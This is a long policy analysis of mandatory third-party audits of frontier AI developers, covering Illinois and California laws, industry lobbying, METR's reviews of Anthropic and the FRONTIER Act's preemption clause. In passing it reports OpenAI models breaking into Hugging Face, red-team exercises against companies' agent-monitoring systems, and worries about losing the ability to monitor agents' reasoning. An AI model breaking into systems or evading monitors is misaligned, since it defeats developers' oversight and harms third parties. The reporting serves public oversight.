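Anthropic argued for outside testing before any state required it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's March 2024 essay, which predicted that some form of third-party testing would be legally required for releasing AI models widely. The company added that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and recommended starting with prototypes.

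Anthropic was more hesitant to support actual bills. It asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. After Wiener made several of them, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The company endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after Wiener amended the bill to remove the audits. Because the amended bill was a transparency law, the endorsement is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought about compulsory audits at the time.

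Anthropic publicly disagreed with OpenAI over SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement to Munis. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which developed into SB 315. SB 3261 also required child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. These child safety provisions would probably have cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic does not allow users under 18.

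In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

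An accompanying framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quotes, would give evaluators access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish their own view of whether the report's conclusions were right. They could not keep or disclose confidential material, but could otherwise publish their concerns. Government or pooled funding would reduce their dependence on the companies they review.

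Amodei's proposal goes well beyond Illinois's law, under which an auditor may conclude only that a company kept its promises. In August, Anthropic supported California's two auditor bills. It also benefited from SB 1119's partial exemption for companies that bar minors, an exemption Forlini attributes to Anthropic's negotiating.

### Google, Meta and the trade groups

Trade groups continued the opposition that OpenAI had abandoned. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against SB 315 in a letter to Illinois, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

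NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked an Illinois House committee to remove the bill's audit requirement. It argued that the bill required companies, under threat of a $3 million penalty, to hire auditors who did not exist to apply standards that nobody had written. It suggested that the state first commission a study of whether qualified evaluators and standards could realistically emerge.

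NetChoice fairly complained about missing standards, but it exaggerated when it called compliance "impossible", because a compliance audit does not need an agreed test of a model's dangers. It also warned about the burden on start-ups, but the revenue threshold exempts them from audits. It objected to the vague term "severe emotional distress" in child-safety provisions that the enacted law does not contain.

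A company can support a bill while its trade association opposes it. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as members of TechNet in October 2025. TechNet opposed SB 813 in July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within ten weeks. When legislators hear industry objections to an audit bill, those objections may therefore come from the industry's less willing members.

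Meta and Google also spent money on state elections. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had set up a super PAC partly to counter state AI regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. By May 2026, super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races, according to Politico.

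### Election spending

Two larger networks competed to influence Congress. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, favours a federal framework over state regulation. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First supports stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

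The main fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who was the RAISE Act's main sponsor and ran for the US House. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, yet its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for the campaign against Bores. Brockman gave the money personally, and in September 2026 he backed out of a further $25 million donation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

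Both networks pulled back after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of election filings, which found that the two had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's win rate was higher partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First helped elect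 Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act, so the next House will include two people who wrote state laws that the industry fought.

It is hard to tell from the results what the money achieved. Democrats won widely for many reasons, and Bores lost although his side spent nearly twice as much as the other side. Public opinion probably had more effect on the companies. In one exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the industry.

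### Did the companies change their minds about the risk?

Anthropic's record fits this explanation best. In 2024, when no state required testing, it predicted that testing would become compulsory. In 2026 it asked for compulsory testing, arguing that the risks had arrived. The strongest evidence in OpenAI's case is that in August 2026 it asked California to regulate the kind of break-in its own models had just carried out.

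The explanation does not fit OpenAI's earlier moves. It went from supporting SB 3444 to endorsing SB 315 in about a month, amid public outrage over the liability shield. The dangers of chatbots for teenagers were also clear well before it accepted strict rules. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, but its lobbyists still opposed AB 1064 that autumn.

### One standard, and less liability

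Most of what OpenAI did before August 2026 is consistent with wanting one predictable standard. The 2025 letter, SB 3444's federal and EU route, and the plan for matching state laws would all have left it with fewer sets of rules to follow. That motive explains the September endorsements less well, because SB 813 and AB 1405 create arrangements that exist only in California, and Lehane wrote that he would prefer federal requirements for technical assessments. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would also make California's law differ from those of New York and Illinois.

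A wish to head off stricter rules explains the rival ballot measure of December 2025, which offered voters existing law in place of new bans. Lehane came close to giving this reason when he told Politico that in the large Democratic states the question had never been whether regulation would happen, but "what kind". The main evidence against this motive is OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill, which included audits. Calvin had expected the company to push for a version without them and was pleasantly surprised. He saw the endorsement as a deliberate reset after some of OpenAI's earlier tactics had failed.

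OpenAI may have accepted audits because it was more concerned about lawsuits. The company supported a bill that would have blocked lawsuits over disasters, based its state strategy on privacy laws that kept people from suing, and backed SB 1119 on the day legislators narrowed families' right to sue. SB 315 does not let members of the public sue either. If OpenAI was choosing between audits and liability, audits were much cheaper, since a yearly audit might cost a company a few million dollars and a single verdict over a mass-casualty event could cost billions.

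### Would regulation hurt rivals more?

Large firms often gain from regulation that smaller competitors cannot afford. The Blaze Media opinion piece *Why every conservative parent should be watching California right now* makes this charge about OpenAI's work with Common Sense Media and calls regulation a "moat". OpenAI (2025) acknowledged the difference in a letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

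But OpenAI made that point to argue for exempting small developers, and the laws it later supported have revenue thresholds that largely exempt them. Anthropic's call for a lower compute threshold is also evidence against the charge, because Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than it affects most competitors.

The explanation is more plausible for the companies that the laws do cover. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company that has just reached $500 million a year, but about 0.003 percent of Anthropic's $65 billion. Companies that already pay for safety work also benefit when the law makes competitors do the same. Fernandez told WIRED that SB 315 would set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". This is a commercial reason to support audits, but legislators can welcome it because it gives the more careful companies a stake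 in keeping the law in place.

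## 2026: what the evidence says about outside audits

OpenAI and Anthropic now support mandatory audits, but nobody has yet done an audit under the Illinois law, and the first are not due until 2028. The closest evidence comes from reviews that AI companies have invited, a New York City law on hiring software, and older kinds of auditing. The invited reviews involve the same companies as the Illinois law but a different task. Older kinds of auditing have the same conflict of interest, though it is much easier to measure whether those auditors were right.

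### What outsiders could see at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In 2026 it tried to estimate how much Anthropic's use of its own models was speeding up the company's research. If models help build better models, a company could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on its review of Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and saw figures on training compute, headcount and the performance of unreleased models. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the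 unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main statistical evidence was an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

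Access affected these findings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the models behind the estimate between July and October 2026 and had not released them. Outsiders could not have tested those models without access from Anthropic. METR also changed its view of what might slow Anthropic down several times as it received more detailed information, so a reviewer who stopped earlier might have published a different answer with equal confidence.

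Unlike METR, an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to materials, but only those "reasonably necessary" to judge compliance. The auditor will also depend on the developer for its fee.

### Judging a company's own risk report

METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, with access to the private version. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

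According to the public version of the report, AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

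A compliance auditor with the unredacted report should notice such a discrepancy, but might not know what to do about it. The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below two. Illinois bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor would have to decide whether a statement about research speed falls under that ban and whether "not yet" misled anyone. A compliance audit is simpler than a risk evaluation only when the company's promises are easy to check, and judging whether a model has crossed a threshold can be as hard as judging how dangerous it is.

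METR (2026) had been more critical in May, finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Illinois law does not clearly require auditors to make that kind of criticism. If a company promised to publish a risk assessment and did so, the auditor could report compliance without checking whether the survey behind it supported its conclusions.

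Practical tests can also find problems that documents do not reveal. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. An auditor who only confirmed that a monitoring system existed, as the company's framework promised, would have missed them.

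### What the public could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

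Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second point is a good reason to keep the methods from competitors, because publishing them would increase the risk that METR was studying. But it is a weak reason to keep them from a state official who is bound to secrecy. Illinois officials have a clear right only to the redacted copy of an audit report, so they could know little more than the public does.

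Redactions do not always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It notes that, with stated exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. The November assessment was probably an extreme case, because it concerned the research methods that companies guard most closely. Illinois audits should involve fewer such secrets, except where a framework covers the security of model weights.

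The Illinois law could easily be amended to give auditors a right METR has, to state whether their findings depended on redacted evidence. Under the act, the developer both makes and explains the redactions. An auditor could ask for this right in its contract, but a developer could hire an auditor who did not ask.

Illinois improves on voluntary reviews in one respect, because developers there will not be able to veto publication. They must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it removed nothing from it.

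### Employees who talk to auditors

METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the internal figures meant. Auditors in Illinois will also depend on employees answering questions frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI may make some employees more cautious.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work in its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the investigation.

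Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him, orally and without details, was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking any intellectual property.

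OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

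Neither side has published enough to show whose account is true. A company must be able to stop employees from giving its secrets to outsiders without permission, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But either way, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell an auditor less.

The state laws do little to protect employees who talk to outside auditors. California's whistleblower rules do not cover reports to them, and the Illinois rules apply to employees who disclose a violation. An engineer who answers an auditor's question when no violation has occurred has no clear protection under either law.

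### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has the longest experience with mandatory AI audits. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Every year, these employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

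The city's rules require the auditor to divide the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices from 13.

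The researchers used the term "null compliance" because they could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The rules cover a tool only if it replaces or outweighs human judgment. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say, conclude that the law does not apply, and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that ignores the law. An employer whose audit went badly may also prefer a small fine to publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although they can accumulate daily.

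Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

New York City did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Job applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them, so a system that waits for complaints will miss most cases.

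Illinois will probably get better basic compliance, because its law covers a handful of well-known companies that must file disclosure statements every year, journalists would notice a missing one, and the maximum fine is far higher. But Illinois has a similar problem with scope, because the duties depend on training compute, which companies calculate themselves. A developer could decide that its newest model falls just below 10^26 operations, and the state would have no easy way to check.

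The comparison with New York is closer for SB 1119, California's law on children's chatbots, which could cover many lesser-known companies. Each company decides for itself whether its product is a companion chatbot, much as New York employers decide whether the law there covers their software. A registry of auditors will not show which companies failed to hire one.

New York's experience also weakens the argument that a lack of standards is the main obstacle to audits. Auditors there had a precise formula, which auditors of frontier AI do not, yet most employers still published no audit.

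### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, India. The state required some industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

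The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the plants that polluted most.

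The trial supports more reform than Illinois adopted. The act bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still switch auditors the next year, which gives the current auditor a reason to be lenient. But the trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment, random assignment or repeat checks. Auditors of AI companies may also care more about their reputations than the Gujarat auditors did, because far more people will read their reports.

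Random assignment would be hard to copy when perhaps eight companies need an audit and few firms can do one. Central payment would be easier, since Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law. It could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Repeat checks need evidence that someone can re-examine. California's record-keeping rule would preserve that evidence, but the Illinois limits on copying might not.

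Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, is an example of how a large and respected auditor can also fail. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen's partners discussed Enron's aggressive accounting in February 2001 and decided to keep the company as a client. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's transactions, and Andersen removed him from its Enron work after Enron complained. Late in 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million and went bankrupt. Andersen's staff had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents, and the firm collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2005.

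One scandal does not show how often consulting fees corrupt an audit, and statistical studies disagree. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to manipulate their earnings. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew found in 2003 that this result depended heavily on how researchers measured the manipulation.

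The stronger lesson is the danger of an auditor depending on one client. Enron supplied less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, though it mattered far more to the Houston office that audited it. An auditor that served only five frontier developers would get an average of 20 percent of its revenue from each.

Congress responded partly by requiring a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire and oversee a public company's auditor. Illinois does not specify who at the developer chooses the auditor. A similar rule there would cost little and make it harder for an executive to replace an auditor after an unwelcome finding.

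### How much access, and how many auditors

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of access an AI auditor might have. Black-box access means querying the model, which any customer can do. White-box access extends to the model's internal workings and includes permission to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information such as training data, code and internal test results. Illinois auditors should get some outside-the-box access but have no clear right to white-box access.

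Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the fourth is continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as an early goal for the most advanced ones. An Illinois audit would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, because it happens once a year and need not include new tests. Even METR acknowledged, after its 2025 review of Anthropic, that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them.

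If audit reports had to state an assurance level, readers could tell a brief check of documents from a deeper investigation. Illinois and California both require auditors to give some information about how deep an audit went, but their descriptions may be hard to compare without a common scale.

Nobody has a reliable count of auditors who could do this work. The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 British firms sold some form of AI assurance, 84 of them specialists. The total includes consultants and firms that test ordinary business software, so it is a poor guide to how many could audit a frontier developer.

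METR's work took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. As a rough estimate, reviews of eight companies at that rate would take four person-years, and even audits ten times as large would need only about 40 people working full-time for a year. Finding enough people therefore seems a smaller obstacle than finding people who understand frontier models, have audit experience and do not depend on the companies.

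Donor funding can help auditors stay independent. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can work without fees from the companies it reviews. Few audit firms could rely on donors this way, and donors may have interests of their own.

Auditors must also protect what they learn. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. The Illinois rule that lets developers keep documents on their own premises therefore has a reasonable purpose. Legislators could keep the documents secure and still preserve the evidence by requiring the developer to store a sealed copy of everything the auditor reviewed, which the state could open if someone later challenged the audit.

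## June to December 2026: Congress drafts a national law

The first audits under the Illinois law are due in 2028, and Congress could override the law before then. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would give frontier developers national safety duties and block many state AI laws. They introduced a narrower bill in July, and in November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. As of early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

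### The June draft: licensed auditors and a three-year freeze

The moratorium that senators rejected in 2025 would have blocked state laws without replacing them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4, 2026, paired preemption with federal duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes duties much like California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, published framework and deadlines for reporting incidents.

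The draft went further than the state laws on audits. CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and every large developer would have to hire one. The IVO would check whether the company followed its framework. It would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough, which Illinois does not require of auditors. Audits would be held every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million.

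In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They would keep their laws on the use and deployment of AI, their general laws, and common-law claims such as product liability. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years. If Congress did not act by then, states could enforce their old laws again, because preemption suspends a state statute without repealing it.

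In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and "preempt" California's law on summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarks. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the draft, a state could no longer enforce its own version of a federalized law, though its attorney general could enforce the federal one.

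Opposition came from both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed passing the draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

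### The FRONTIER Act: who has to do what

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft for seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers above it into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

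| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

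The federal bill's spending test covers well-funded laboratories with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue test misses, but it leaves out some companies that the states cover. A company with $600 million in revenue last year that spent only $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the bill.

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the thresholds every two years. The under secretary may raise but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to adopt the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic recommends.

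The yearly federal compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, including the developer's right to choose the auditor and restrict note-taking. It covers only the framework, while the Illinois audit also covers transparency reports and false statements. However, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by promising almost nothing. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that hired its auditor 90 days late could owe $90 million, compared with at most $3 million in Illinois.

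### What a licensed IVO would do

A very large developer would need both the yearly audit and an IVO. The IVO must decide whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is much harder than checking compliance, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. The test could also allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one.

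If an IVO reports on June 1 that a company's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, the report goes to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company must explain by June 15 what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. By July 1 the company must send the under secretary a summary and publish a redacted report. The bill does not require the company to adopt the IVO's recommendations, though the under secretary's regulations may.

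If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and up to 90 days under a renewable final order. None of the state laws gives an official that power.

The bill would also fix several weaknesses in the Illinois audits. The IVO would report directly to the government, federal officials could ask for the unredacted report, and both the IVO and the developer would have to keep the supporting materials for at least five years. The company would still choose its IVO, but the IVO could lose its licence if a model it verified proved unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the company ignored the advice. This resembles the repeat checks in the Gujarat trial, but it might happen only after something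 has gone wrong.

In exchange, IVOs would get strong protection from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its legal obligations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. California legislators removed a comparable immunity for developers from SB 813, but the case for protecting IVOs is stronger because no small audit firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, and developers would remain liable under ordinary law. However, a careless IVO would risk little besides losing its licence.

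The July bill omits the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. It would let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it does not forbid employers to retaliate. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, H.R. 3460, which has been in committee since May 2025.

### Does "new" spare laws already enacted?

Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The effect on California, New York and Illinois depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define.

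On one reading, "new" obligations are those created after Congress acts, so states could not add any, but the three existing laws would stand. This is the most natural reading in everyday English. The result would be odd, since companies would still face three state regimes while the other 47 states could not copy them. Illinois could keep its audit but might not be able to improve it.

"New" could instead mean additional to what the federal act requires. A state could then enforce duties that duplicate federal ones, but none that go further. The words "adopt or enforce" support this reading, because a ban on enforcement applies more easily to existing laws than a ban on adoption. But Congress has used clearer language for this purpose in the Federal Meat Inspection Act, which bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

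The sponsors seem to have intended even broader preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names the California, New York and Illinois laws. But if the clause preempts all three laws entirely, the word "new" adds nothing to the sentence, and courts prefer readings that give every word some effect. Judges also give limited weight to a summary from one sponsor's office.

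Given the summary and the phrase "adopt or enforce", a court would more likely than not apply the clause to existing laws, but this is far from certain, and litigation could take years. Congress could remove the doubt by writing that the clause applies to laws adopted "before, on or after" the date of enactment, or only to laws adopted after that date.

The June freeze would have ended after three years, but the FRONTIER Act has no end date, and section 9 contains no delay. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that states would lose their powers immediately while a market for auditors took years to develop. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, and courts read the clause broadly, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement from that day, but the federal requirement would not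 begin until a year later. The under secretary would have until August 28, 2027 to set up a system to receive incident reports, so companies might have no working duty to report for almost six months. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing and praised the bill's audit provisions, wants state laws to remain until the federal replacements are ready, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

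### What the savings clauses protect

Section 9(c) lets states keep several kinds of law:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI, as long as these impose no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release
- laws specifically about protecting minors from harm caused by the use of AI
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI

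State whistleblower protections would probably survive without a savings clause, because protecting employees is not one of the three blocked areas, but they might cover less. Illinois protects employees who disclose violations of its AI law, and if the state could no longer enforce most of that law, there would be fewer violations to disclose.

The bill's definitions create a gap for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill would block state rules on transparency and auditing for "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk from a frontier model. A state might therefore remain free to require audits of a strong model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. The block on incident reporting covers safety or security incidents involving any "AI model", so a state could be barred from requiring incident reports about that same model, even though the federal bill does not require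 them either.

### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary of a version of the bill that would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The change would replace the section 9(b) clause, but Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Politico reported that Trahan also wanted broader incident reporting and new audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It also reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

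A floor shifts the dispute from the meaning of "new" to the meaning of "more protective". The result may depend on whether a court or agency compares single duties or whole statutes. The Illinois audit covers more subjects than the federal one, but the federal bill has minimum standards, higher penalties and licensed IVOs. The Illinois law would count as more protective if only the audits are compared, but might not if the whole statutes are. Federal health privacy rules, which face the same problem, define "more stringent" and let states ask the health department for a ruling. Trahan's bill would need something similar to avoid sending every comparison to court.

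### Four state rules under the three versions

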